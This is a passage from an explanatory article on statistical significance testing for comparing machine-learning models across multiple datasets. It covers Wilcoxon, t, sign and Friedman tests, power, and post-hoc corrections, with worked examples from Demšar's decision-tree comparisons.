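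The other limitation is that the Wilcoxon p-value has a minimum that depends on the number of datasets. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmarking framework for neural networks that work on graphs, gives the smallest possible two-tailed value for S pairs as 2 × 2⁻ˢ, which occurs when one model leads on every dataset. With five datasets the minimum is 0.0625, so no Wilcoxon result can be significant at the 5% level. With ten it is 0.002. The t-test has no such minimum. In the invented table of six text-classification datasets, where B led on five by 1.7 points on average, the t-test gives p = 0.03, the Wilcoxon test 0.0625 and the sign test 0.22.

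### One extreme dataset

In the tree example, the tuned tree has its largest lead on lymphography. Changing its score on that dataset alone shows how sensitive each method is to one unusual result. The table below gives two-tailed p-values, first for the published scores, then with the tuned tree scoring perfectly on lymphography, and then with it only guessing there.

| | Published (0.838) | Perfect (1.000) | Guessing (0.500) |
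|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead of tuned | +0.0155 | +0.0271 | −0.0086 |
| Paired t-test | 0.014 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Wilcoxon test | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| Sign test | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.18 |

In the middle column, the tuned tree has improved, yet the difference is no longer significant under the t-test. The extreme lead raises the average from 0.0155 to 0.0271 but nearly triples the standard deviation, so t falls from 2.85 to 1.72. The Wilcoxon result doesn't change, because the largest lead already had rank 14 and cannot go higher.

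In the last column, one failure by the tuned tree reverses which model has the better average, although the tuned tree still leads on nine of the other 13 datasets. The Wilcoxon rank sums still favour it, 79 to 26, but the difference is no longer significant. Whether one failure should outweigh nine modest gains depends on how the model will be used. A hospital whose main task was lymphography might think it should. Demšar argues that people generally prefer models that behave well on as many problems as possible, which favours ranks over averages.

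The permutation test, which Urbano and colleagues also study, uses the full size of the leads without reacting to a perfect score as the t-test does. If the models are equally good, the labels A and B are arbitrary and can be swapped on any dataset, which reverses the sign of its lead. The 12 non-zero leads have 4,096 possible combinations of signs, and 15 of them give the tuned tree an average lead at least as high as the observed one. Doubling that proportion to cover the other direction gives p = 0.007, both for the published scores and with a perfect score on lymphography.

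### Which test rejects most often?

Demšar then ran the tests on real results from seven learning algorithms on forty datasets from the public UCI repository. The algorithms were four decision-tree learners (three of them versions of C4.5), two kinds of naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) and a nearest-neighbour method. Demšar had already measured the accuracy of every algorithm on every dataset with ten-fold cross-validation.

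For each pair of algorithms, a program drew ten of the forty datasets at random, ran the tests on the ten leads, and repeated this 1,000 times. To imitate a researcher who picks datasets that suit a new method, the chance of drawing a dataset was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−k·d))

where d is the lead of the favoured algorithm on that dataset and k sets the strength of the bias. At k = 0 all datasets are equally likely. At k = 15, with accuracies as fractions, a dataset where the favoured algorithm leads by five points is about twice as likely to enter the sample as one where it trails by five.

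The experiment recorded each test's average p-value and the number of draws, out of 1,000, in which it rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level. In the published table for k = 15, which covers all 21 pairs of algorithms, the Wilcoxon test rejected most often in every pair, in 635 draws on average. The t-test averaged 361, the t-test on relative leads 347, and the sign test 310. The order of the other three varied between pairs, and the sign test rejected more often than the ordinary t-test in seven of them. For C4.5 with tuned leaf size against naive Bayes with discretised attributes, the t-test never rejected, while the sign test rejected in 156 draws and the Wilcoxon test in 351. A few datasets with very large leads could produce that pattern, much as the perfect lymphography score did.

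Demšar also measured replicability, or how consistent a test's results are across draws of datasets. The Wilcoxon test was the most replicable when measured by the variance of its p-values, but appeared the least replicable when measured by the probability that two draws lead to the same verdict. The second measure penalises a test whose p-values fall near 0.05, and would give a perfect score to a test that never rejected the null hypothesis. When comparing plain C4.5 with the version with tuned leaf size, the Wilcoxon test rejected in 521 of 1,000 draws, so two draws agree about half the time. The t-test rejected in only 154, so two draws agree 74% of the time, mostly because neither rejects.

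Based on these results, Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon test unless there are many datasets or good reasons to expect normally distributed leads. The argument is that the t-test should reject more often than the Wilcoxon test when its assumptions hold. It rejected less often, so real leads presumably violate them.

That argument has a gap, because the experiment counted rejections without knowing which were correct. A faulty test that always rejected would have scored 1,000 in every pair. Demšar chose not to measure error rates, calling the attempt a "pointless exercise". The tests treat the size of a lead differently, so they compare models in different respects, and the correct verdict depends partly on which test is chosen. To know which rejections were correct, a researcher would also have to invent artificial models and datasets, and the result would follow from what the researcher assumed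 about them. Theory already predicts that the t-test fails on small, non-normal samples, but it cannot predict how non-normal real leads are, so the experiment examined that.

The Wilcoxon test's advantage is also suspiciously large. In 19 of the 21 pairs its average p-value is at most 0.6 times that of the t-test, and often about half, for example 0.08 against 0.16 and 0.22 against 0.41. A program could produce this halving by reporting one-tailed p-values for the Wilcoxon test and two-tailed values for the t-test. The paper mixed up the two kinds at least once, in its mislabelled table for the sign test, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell whether it happened here as well. If it did, the Wilcoxon test was actually run at a 10% level, and part of its advantage is an artefact.

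On these forty datasets, the choice of test often decided whether a comparison was significant. The experiment cannot show that the test with the most rejections was right. Its 1,000 repetitions also add no evidence about other collections, because they all drew from the same forty datasets.

### Simulations where the truth is known

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, ran the kind of simulation that Demšar chose not to run. They compare two search systems over a set of queries, so their sample size is the number of queries. The arithmetic is the same as for comparing models across datasets, but the samples are usually larger.

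Urbano and colleagues fitted statistical models to the scores of real search systems and used the models to generate scores on new queries. They made two systems equally good on average, or gave one a known advantage, and counted the errors over more than 500 million p-values. The t-test and the permutation test produced false positives at close to the intended rate with 25, 50 and 100 queries. The Wilcoxon and sign tests generally produced too many, and the problem tended to get worse with more queries. The sign test had the least power, while the Wilcoxon, t and permutation tests were nearly equal, with a much smaller gap than in Demšar's experiment.

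A count of rejections doesn't show how many significant results are in the wrong direction. With 50 queries and a true advantage of 0.01 on a common measure of search quality, the t-test found a significant difference in 9.5% of cases, and 7.3% of those favored the worse system.

Urbano later isolated the cause of the Wilcoxon test's false positives. The simulation drew leads from distributions with an average of zero and varying skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a symmetric distribution. Each cell below shows the percentage of 100,000 samples in which a test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference.

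| Sample size | t-test, skewness 1 | Wilcoxon, skewness 1 | t-test, skewness 3 | Wilcoxon, skewness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0 | 0 | 13.6 | 0 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 31.6 |
| 500 | 5.1 | 45.2 | 5.4 | 99.2 |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 100 | 5.1 | 100 |

When the differences between two models are skewed, a larger sample makes the t-test more reliable but the Wilcoxon test less reliable, because the Wilcoxon test can then give a significant result from the skew alone. A skewness of 1 is not unusual. About a quarter of the system pairs in Urbano's retrieval data exceed it, and the 14 leads in the tree example have a skewness of about 1.1.

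Urbano concludes that retrieval researchers should give up the Wilcoxon test. The case against it is weaker for comparisons across datasets. Most of these have between 5 and 30 rows, where moderate skewness distorts the Wilcoxon test much less than at 500 rows, and where the t-test also produces too many false positives. The simulations also count every rejection as an error when the average lead is zero, but someone who wants to know which model usually wins would not count all of them as errors.

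Unlike some other simulation studies, *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Urbano, 2019) found that the Wilcoxon test kept its intended error rate. This is probably because, when the null hypothesis was true, the study generated both systems' results independently from the same model. Swapping the systems then changes nothing, so the leads are symmetric, as the test assumes. The disagreement is therefore about whether two real systems with equal averages have symmetric leads, and the retrieval data suggest that they often don't.

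Outside information retrieval, the Wilcoxon test remains the usual choice. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of time series classification datasets, advises researchers to use it with a significance level of 0.05 or lower "to satisfy reviewers". *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (2025) still presents it as a common way to compare two models over several datasets, and lists symmetry among its requirements. Researchers who follow that advice should look at the difference between the models on each dataset before trusting the p-value. If a few large gains outweigh many small losses, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test can favour different models, and researchers have to say which kind of "better" they are claiming.

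## How much more can a test across datasets detect than separate tests?

In Demšar's thought experiment, model A beats model B on 1,000 independent datasets but never significantly, so the count of significant wins is zero. If the models were equally good, the probability that one of them would win on all 1,000 would be less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

This case could hardly happen in practice, because a gain large enough to put A ahead on every dataset would be significant on many of them. In a milder case, A's true gain is one standard error on every dataset. A will then lead on about 841 of the 1,000 datasets, and about 170 of the differences will be significant. Somebody who counts only those ignores the other 830 results, which are unconvincing individually but overwhelming together, since A leads in about 673 of them and trails in about 157.

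### Two sources of error

Let d be A's average true gain over B on datasets of this kind, and let s be the standard error of the measured lead on one dataset. If both models answer each question once, s can be approximated by √(p/n), as in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From* (2026), where n is the number of questions and p is the share that exactly one model gets right. With n = 1,000 and p = 10%, s is one percentage point.

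A separate test on one dataset has the signal

d / s

and finds a significant gain when the measured lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Its power is therefore about Φ(d/s − 1.96), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

A test across datasets averages N leads. Chance moves each of them by about s, and the between-dataset spread, written τ here, adds to the scatter. A single lead therefore has a variance of s² + τ², and averaging N leads divides this by N. The signal is

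d / √((s² + τ²) / N)

and the power follows from the same formula as before. If A's gain is the same on every dataset, τ is zero and the signal is √N times d/s. Twenty datasets then do the work of one dataset with twenty times as many questions. If the gain varies, the advantage shrinks. The test across datasets has the stronger signal only when N is larger than 1 + τ²/s².

### Twenty datasets and a gain of one point

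Take d = 1 point, s = 1 point and N = 20, and suppose first that τ = 0, so that A is better by exactly one point on all 20 datasets. Each separate test has 17% power, so a paper that used them would report three or four significant gains. Readers might conclude that A is better only on those datasets. They would also overestimate its lead there, because the significant leads would average 2.5 points.

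Correcting for 20 tests with Bonferroni's method cuts the power of each test to 2%. In about 65% of such experiments, no dataset would show a significant gain, even though the model is better on all of them.

The test across datasets has a signal of 4.47 and 99% power, so it would nearly always detect that A is better on average. Even the sign test, which needs 15 wins out of 20, has 92% power. A researcher could also build a valid test from the significant wins alone. If the models were equal, a given model would collect three or more significant wins in only 1.3% of experiments, so three could serve as the threshold. In this example, that test has 68% power, less than the sign test's 92%, because it discards the non-significant leads.

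Real gains vary across datasets, and the next table shows results for gains that do. The third column gives the expected number of datasets on which A is truly worse. The last column gives the expected results of the separate tests, without correction.

| Between-dataset spread τ | Power, average lead | A truly worse | Power, sign test | Significant wins and losses for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 99% | 0 of 20 | 92% | 3.4 and 0.0 |
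| 1 point | 89% | 3 of 20 | 66% | 5.0 and 0.4 |
| 2 points | 52% | 6 of 20 | 32% | 6.7 and 1.9 |

With a spread of one point, a paper can usually support the claim that A is better on average, but not that it is better on every dataset. With a spread of two points, the test across datasets has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance. Two teams that ran the same comparison on different samples of 20 datasets would reach different verdicts about half the time, and a non-significant result would be very weak evidence about whether A is better. The separate tests become more informative as the spread grows, because some of the true gains and losses are now large enough to detect. A report of seven significant wins and two significant losses would be more informative than a report of only a non-significant average.

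These figures apply when s and τ are known. A paired t-test has to estimate the scatter from the 20 leads, which lowers its power slightly, to about 99%, 85% and 48%.

A spread twice as large as the average gain is realistic, judging by one large comparison. In *Random forest versus logistic regression*, Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018) compared the two standard methods on 243 datasets. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, while logistic regression computes a weighted sum of an item's features. The forest was more accurate by 2.9 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 3.8. Across 243 datasets, an interval of that width implies that the leads have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The average gain is then 0.46 times the standard deviation, close to the 0.45 in the bottom row of the table.

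With 243 datasets, the random forest's overall lead over logistic regression is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the leads on individual datasets are roughly normally distributed, a study with 20 datasets from the same collection would have detected the overall lead about half the time, and a study with five about one time in eight. The forest was ahead on only about 69% of the datasets, so logistic regression still has a substantial chance of doing better on a new dataset.

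### More questions or more datasets?

Adding questions to each dataset reduces s but doesn't change τ. In the example with τ = 2, quadrupling the questions on each dataset halves s and raises power from 52% to 58%. With unlimited questions, power would reach only 61%. Doubling the number of datasets to 40, each with the original number of questions, raises power to 81%.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of questions among datasets. The variance of the average lead is s²/N + τ²/N. Spreading the same questions over more datasets increases s² in proportion to N, so the first term stays the same while the second falls. Many small datasets are therefore better than a few large ones, provided that they are different enough, since related datasets add less information than their number suggests.

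The same limit applies to repeated sampling. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a calculation Miller published in 2024, in which collecting more responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test finds with a chosen power, usually 80%. Extra responses average out the randomness in a model's answers and can be a cheap way to sharpen a comparison on one benchmark, but they don't show whether another benchmark would favour the other model.

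To reach 80% power at the 5% level, the signal has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Solving for the number of datasets gives

N ≈ 7.85 × (s² + τ²) / d²

which comes to 8 datasets for τ = 0, 16 for τ = 1 and 40 for τ = 2. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* compares datasets to the patients in a drug trial, and treats the question of how many to use as a statistical one. In practice, according to *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), researchers usually decide by what is available and what they can afford to compute.

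A researcher who has to use a fixed collection can calculate what size of difference it could detect. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) does this for 100 test problems and a one-sided test at the 1% level. If the true average difference is a quarter of the scatter, power is only about 55%. The difference would have to be 0.32 times the scatter for power to reach 80%.

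All such planning depends on τ, which nobody knows in advance. A pilot study can estimate it by subtracting s² from the variance of the leads, but a standard deviation estimated from five datasets is typically off by about a third. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns more generally that a small or unrepresentative pilot can understate the variance and make a weak design look adequate.

### The minimum number of datasets

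With five datasets, neither the sign test nor the Wilcoxon test can give a two-tailed p-value below 0.0625, so no result is significant at the 5% level, however large the leads. If model A led by 20 points on all five, separate tests would clearly show that it is better on those datasets, but five wins are still limited evidence about a sixth. A model that is better on only 60% of datasets would win on all five about 8% of the time.

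A two-sided sign test needs at least six datasets to reach p < 0.05, and with six, model A must win on all of them (p = 0.031). If A's true gain is one standard error on every dataset, it wins each with probability 84% and wins all six only 35% of the time. With eight datasets, A must still win on all of them, because seven wins give p = 0.07, so the test's power falls to 25%. With nine, the test allows one loss, and its power rises to 57%. The Wilcoxon test is less erratic because, with seven or more datasets, it allows a loss if that loss is among the smallest differences.

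The paired t-test can reach significance with five datasets, but for the gain in the example, its power is only about 40% if τ = 0 and 23% if τ = 1.

The typical machine-learning paper uses three to five datasets, too few for either the sign test or the Wilcoxon test to reach significance. Only 6% of the empirical results at NeurIPS and 8% at ICLR, two leading conferences, use more than ten datasets, according to a survey cited in *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022). That study used 13 prediction tasks and took about 520,000 hours of processor time. Only four of the tasks were available at the largest size, 100,000 records, and the study attributes some non-significant differences at that size to the small number of tasks. The computation required makes it hard to add datasets when researchers must retrain a model on each one. Scoring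 an already trained language model on another benchmark usually takes much less computation.

### What the averaged claim leaves out

A significant result across datasets supports a claim about the average, or about what usually happens. It does not identify the datasets on which A is better, and A may be worse on some of them. In the table above, the test has 89% power even though A is truly worse on about three of the 20 datasets. Researchers who need to name the datasets have to use separate tests, which have low power. Alternatively, they can use Dror and colleagues' method to estimate the number of datasets on which A is better.

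Some studies pool the individual questions of all their benchmarks, which gives a very large sample but leaves τ out of the calculation. The pooled result can be valid for the questions in those benchmarks, but it overstates the evidence about other benchmarks. Suppose that A and B are equally good on average over all datasets of a certain kind, with τ = 2, s = 1 and N = 20 as before. A test on the pooled questions uses a standard error of 0.22 points, while the average lead varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points from one sample of datasets to another. The test would find a significant difference in 38% of experiments, though the difference would exist only on the chosen datasets.

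The two calculations can give different answers on real results. *When Should LLMs Reason* (2026) compares ways of deciding when a language model should reason at length before it answers. It tests the differences once on 23,061 pooled questions, where large benchmarks carry more weight, and once on the average lead on each of 15 benchmarks, where all benchmarks count equally. Some comparisons are significant in one analysis but not the other. The paper rightly reports both, because the analyses weight the benchmarks differently and treat different sources of variation as chance.

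*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models. It measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in six language models with 200 responses per condition each. The comparisons for single models have estimated power between 42% and 80%. Pooling all 1,200 responses per condition gives a difference of 12.8 points and an estimated power above 99%, and five of the six models change in the same direction. The pooled analysis treats the responses as independent draws, so its result describes only these six models. The power estimate also adds little to the p-value, because the study computed it from the observed difference, and a large observed difference always produces high estimated power.

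### Naive Bayes and AODE on 54 datasets

A real comparison has the same structure as Demšar's invented one. *Time for a change* compares naive Bayes, which assumes that an item's features are independent of one another within each class, with averaged one-dependence estimators (AODE), which relax that assumption. The paper evaluates both models with ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation on each of 54 datasets. A t-test corrected for overlapping training sets gives a p-value for each dataset.

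Nineteen of the 54 separate tests are significant, and all of them favour AODE. A researcher who reported only these would say that AODE is better on about a third of the datasets. The published averages favour AODE more strongly. It leads on 44 datasets, naive Bayes leads on eight, and two are ties. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 52 non-zero differences gives z = −4.8 and a p-value of about 0.0000016.

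A count of significant wins ignores the 35 non-significant datasets. AODE leads on 25 of them and naive Bayes on eight. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven in about one experiment in 220 (p = 0.005), so these datasets would be enough to reject the null hypothesis even without the 19 significant ones.

Whether a separate test finds a significant difference on a dataset depends heavily on s. AODE's lead of 0.2 points on a hepatitis dataset is significant (p = 0.048), while its lead of 5.6 points on a dataset about unstored squash is not (p = 0.30). Naive Bayes has its largest lead, 4.4 points, on a dataset about grub damage (p = 0.09). The signed-rank test shows that AODE tends to be ahead, by a median of 0.7 points, but it can't determine whether naive Bayes's lead on the grub damage dataset is real.

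The 54 datasets also amount to fewer than 54 independent samples, because three are versions of an artificial problem called "monks" and three are about solar flares. But the p-value is near one in a million, so some overlap would not change the conclusion.

Other pairs in the same study show that the number of significant separate tests poorly predicts the result across datasets. J48 is a version of the C4.5 decision-tree learner, and grafted J48 adds branches to the finished tree.

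| Pair | Significant separate tests, out of 54 | Signed-rank p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | 19 | 0.0000016 |
| Naive Bayes and J48 | 27 | 0.463 |
| J48 and grafted J48 | 4 | below 0.001 |

Naive Bayes and J48 differ significantly on half of the datasets, but the differences almost certainly go both ways, so neither model is better overall. The separate tests show which datasets suit which model, which is what a user would want to know. J48 and its grafted variant are hard to tell apart on any single dataset, but the small differences favor the same model so consistently that the signed-rank test detects them easily.

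### Underpowered studies in language processing

Statistical power received little attention in language processing until Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the power of typical experiments in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They began with GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. From 14 papers they gathered 119 accuracy comparisons, 57 of which were claimed as improvements. They then estimated each task's minimum detectable effect for a comparison with the best model of the time.

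MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, and its test set has 1,725 pairs. A new model had to be 1.62 points better to have an 80% chance of a significant result, but the average claimed improvement was 0.63. By the formula above, a true gain of that size would be significant about one time in five. On SST-2, where models label film-review sentences as positive or negative, a new model had to be 1.02 points better, and the average claim was 0.57. On the large tasks, the average claims were big enough to detect. QQP has 390,965 pairs of questions, so a gain of 0.11 points was detectable, and the average claim was 0.36.

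Few of the papers had tested for significance, so Card and colleagues predicted what such tests would have found. About 46% of the comparisons had adequate predicted power, and about 51% would have been significant. They suggested that the field consider retiring MRPC and SST-2 as a basis for comparing models. These analyses cover one task at a time. Card and colleagues cite Demšar in a footnote and leave the power of claims about several tasks to future work, although GLUE is meant to support such claims.

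Comparisons by human raters were no better. In the most common design, three raters judge each of 100 texts. With typical variation between raters, this design could detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *Human evaluations in NLP are even more under-powered than you think*, added that researchers usually treat the steps between ratings as equal. In their simulations, statistical models that use only the order of the ratings were better at detecting small differences.

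The more recent *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From* refines the calculation for a single benchmark. It computes a minimum detectable effect for each comparison instead of one for each benchmark, because the effect depends on how often the two models disagree. In some of its comparisons, the two setups disagree on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions. A 3.0-point gain in those comparisons is stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain between setups that disagree more often.

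The best measurements for claims across tasks come from *Position* (Oh, 2026), which analyzes ten public leaderboards. Oh ran a Wilcoxon test across the tasks for every pair of top models on each leaderboard. The table below shows six of the ten leaderboards. Its last column is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads, which corresponds to d/√(s² + τ²) in the formulas above.

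| Leaderboard | Tasks | Pairs with p < 0.05 | Average standardised lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSFM-Bench (time series, absolute error) | 72 | 58% | 0.33 |
| HELM MMLU (exam subjects) | 57 | 75% | 0.53 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 49% | 0.51 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 36% | 0.40 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 9% | 0.40 |
| TabArena (tables, several classes) | 8 | 7% | 0.32 |

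A standardised lead of 0.4 requires about 49 tasks for 80% power, and most of these leaderboards have far fewer. The percentages do not estimate power, because some pairs may be practically equal. Oh did not correct them for testing 190 pairs on most leaderboards. The 57 exam subjects of MMLU share a format, so they carry less information than 57 unrelated datasets would.

The two leaderboards with eight tasks can barely separate their top models. With eight tasks, a Wilcoxon test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis 3.9% of the time, and on these leaderboards it rejected in only 7% and 9% of pairs. Because one model has to come out ahead, two equally good models would show an average standardised lead of about 0.32 over eight tasks, which is also the figure for TabArena's top 20.

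## How do you compare more than two models at once?

Papers usually compare several models, and many authors test each pair separately. Comparing k models this way takes k(k − 1)/2 tests, so seven models need 21. Demšar gives the example of a paper that runs all 21 paired t-tests on seven algorithms, then reports that A beat B and C, that A and E beat D, and that no other pair differed. If the seven algorithms were equally good, 21 tests at the 5% level would still produce one significant difference on average, and about 44% of such studies would have at least one. Readers could not tell which of the reported wins were due to chance.

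The usual method has two stages. An omnibus test checks whether any of the models differ, and if it rejects the null hypothesis, post-hoc tests check which pairs differ. For the omnibus test, Demšar considered repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which uses the models' scores, and the Friedman test, which uses their ranks.

### Four versions of one decision tree

Demšar's worked example adds two versions of C4.5 to the pair compared in the Wilcoxon test. Besides m, the minimum leaf size, C4.5 has a setting called cf, which controls how heavily it prunes the finished tree. The plain version keeps both settings fixed. Of the other three, one tunes m, one tunes cf and one tunes both. The table gives the ranks of all four versions and the AUCs of the two new ones. The AUCs of the other two are in the earlier table.

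| Dataset | AUC, tuned cf | AUC, tuned both | Rank, plain | Rank, tuned m | Rank, tuned cf | Rank, tuned both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | 0.771 | 0.798 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.590 | 0.569 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.968 | 0.967 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Contraceptive method choice | 0.654 | 0.657 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ionosphere | 0.886 | 0.898 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
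| Iris | 0.916 | 0.931 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Liver disorders | 0.609 | 0.685 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 0.563 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Lymphography | 0.866 | 0.875 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Primary tumor | 0.965 | 0.962 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rheumatism | 0.614 | 0.669 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting | 0.975 | 0.975 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wine | 0.946 | 0.970 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
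| Average | 0.809 | 0.827 | 3.143 | 2.000 | 2.893 | 1.964 |

Tied models each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill. Two versions score 0.975 on the voting data but have different ranks, presumably because their unrounded scores differ.

### What ANOVA assumes

ANOVA splits the variation in the score table into differences between models, differences between datasets, and a remainder treated as noise. The F statistic is the variation between models divided by the noise, after dividing each by its degrees of freedom. In the example, the average AUCs are 0.805, 0.820, 0.809 and 0.827, and F = 4.45. With 3 and 39 degrees of freedom, p = 0.009, so we reject the hypothesis that the four versions are equally good.

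That p-value depends on two assumptions. One is that the noise follows a normal distribution. Scores on a mixed set of problems may not meet this assumption, but Demšar considers this a minor issue because many statisticians would still use ANOVA unless the distribution clearly had two peaks.

The more serious assumption is sphericity, which means that the leads vary equally for every pair of models. It often fails for real models. Two versions of the same program tend to do well and badly on the same datasets, so the leads between them vary less than the leads between unrelated methods. Even among the four trees, the standard deviation of the leads ranges from 0.018 (tuned m against tuned both) to 0.032 (plain against tuned cf), a threefold difference in variance. ANOVA pools all the pairs into one estimate of noise, which is too small for some pairs and too large for others. This is why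 Demšar warns that violations harm the post-hoc tests even more than ANOVA.

*Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated* (Blanca, Arnau and colleagues, 2023) reports that violations of sphericity have an important effect on the rate of false positives, and that most textbooks recommend an adjusted test. The common Greenhouse–Geisser adjustment lowers the degrees of freedom according to how unequal the variances are. In the tree example, it raises p from 0.009 to about 0.02.

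Demšar preferred the Friedman test, which assumes neither normality nor sphericity of the scores. Milton Friedman, who devised it, compared it with ANOVA on 56 problems in 1940. At the 5% level, both tests found a difference in 22 problems and neither did in 28. Of the other six, the Friedman test alone found a difference in four and ANOVA alone in two. Demšar repeated the experiment on random sets of ten datasets with all seven algorithms. The Friedman test rejected the null hypothesis more often than ANOVA when the algorithms were similar, and about as often when they were far apart. As in the experiment with two models, we don't know which rejections were correct, so the result supports the choice only weakly. Demšar also argues that the Friedman test is easy to compute and that average ranks summarize results on very different datasets better than average scores do.

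### The Friedman test

The Friedman test ranks the models on each dataset and averages the ranks. If all the models are equally good, each average rank should be close to (k + 1)/2, which is 2.5 for four models. The statistic measures how far the average ranks R₁ to R_k are from that value:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4]

With N = 14 and k = 4, the factor in front is 8.4. The squared ranks add up to 26.105, and the subtracted term is 25, so χ² = 8.4 × 1.105 = 9.28. The chi-squared critical value for k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom is 7.81, and p = 0.026.

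Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that this version is too conservative, and proposed a correction:

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²)

χ² reaches its maximum, N(k − 1), when the models rank in the same order on every dataset. Here that maximum is 42, and F = 13 × 9.28 / (42 − 9.28) = 3.69. The critical value with 3 and 39 degrees of freedom is 2.85, so the test rejects the null hypothesis, with p = 0.02.

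Demšar's formula ignores ties, although standard texts adjust for them. Ties reduce the variance of the ranks, so the unadjusted statistic is too small. In the example, the adjustment raises χ² from 9.28 to 10.23 and F from 3.69 to 4.19, and p falls to about 0.012. The conclusion stays the same, but ties could matter more on easy benchmarks where several models get the same score.

The Friedman test ranks the models on each dataset and ignores the size of the differences between them. With only two models and no ties, its χ² statistic reduces to (wins − losses)²/N, where N is the number of datasets, which is the large-sample version of the sign test. The test loses less information with more models, because a rank among several models is more informative than a win or a loss. If the noise were normal and sphericity held, ANOVA would need about 64 datasets to match the Friedman test's power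 on 100 when comparing two models, 76 when comparing four, and 87 when comparing ten.

### Which pairs differ?

A significant Friedman test shows only that some of the four trees differ. To find out which, Demšar uses the Nemenyi test, in which two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The square root is the standard error of the gap between two average ranks. If all models are equal, every ranking of them on a dataset is equally likely, so the gap between two models' ranks has variance k(k + 1)/6. Averaging over N datasets divides this variance by N. For the trees, the standard error is 0.488. The multiplier q replaces the usual 1.96 and allows for the largest gap that chance would produce among k models. At the 5% level, q is 2.569 for four models.

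The critical difference is therefore 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25. The average ranks of the best and worst versions differ by only 3.143 − 1.964 = 1.18, so the post-hoc test finds no significant difference between any pair, even though the omnibus test rejects the null hypothesis. In that case, Demšar writes, a researcher may conclude only that some of the models differ. At the 10% level, the critical difference falls to 1.12, and the plain version is significantly worse than both the version with tuned m and the version with both settings tuned.

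The Wilcoxon test on just the plain version and the version with tuned m gave p = 0.0085, but the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between them, with average ranks 1.14 apart. This is partly because the Nemenyi test corrects for comparing six pairs. Multiplying 0.0085 by six, as Holm's method does with the smallest of six p-values, gives 0.051. Another reason is that average ranks ignore how large the leads are. The Tukey test, ANOVA's counterpart to the Nemenyi test, uses the size of the leads and finds one significant difference, between the plain version and the version with both settings tuned.

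The standard error is a third reason. Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* that it is correct when all the models are equal but typically too large when they are not, which reduces the test's power. For the plain version and the version with tuned m, the formula assumes that the gap in rank has a variance of 3.33 per dataset, but the observed variance is 2.02.

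### Comparing every model with a control

A researcher who proposes one new method, or one change to an old one, often doesn't need to compare every pair of models. If the question is whether tuning improves on plain C4.5, the plain version is the control, and only the k − 1 = 3 comparisons with it matter. Dividing each gap by the standard error gives a z-value, and the normal distribution gives its p-value.

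| Version compared with plain C4.5 | Gap in average rank | z | p | Bonferroni–Dunn threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned both | 1.179 | 2.416 | 0.016 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| Tuned m | 1.143 | 2.342 | 0.019 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| Tuned cf | 0.250 | 0.512 | 0.607 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni–Dunn test applies the Bonferroni correction to these three comparisons. It finds one significant difference, since only the version with both settings tuned has a p-value below 0.0167. A researcher can also run the test by computing a critical difference, using a critical value of 2.394 in place of 2.569. The result is 1.168, which Demšar rounds down to 1.16, and the version with only m tuned falls just short with a rank gap of 1.143. Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each rejection, so it also finds a significant difference for that version.

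Demšar also describes Hochberg's procedure, which works from the largest p-value down to the smallest, and Hommel's, which is more complicated. Both reject slightly more hypotheses than Holm's, but they rely on an assumption about the p-values that may not always hold. In Demšar's experiments, Holm's and Hochberg's procedures gave practically the same results, so there is little to gain from the extra assumption.

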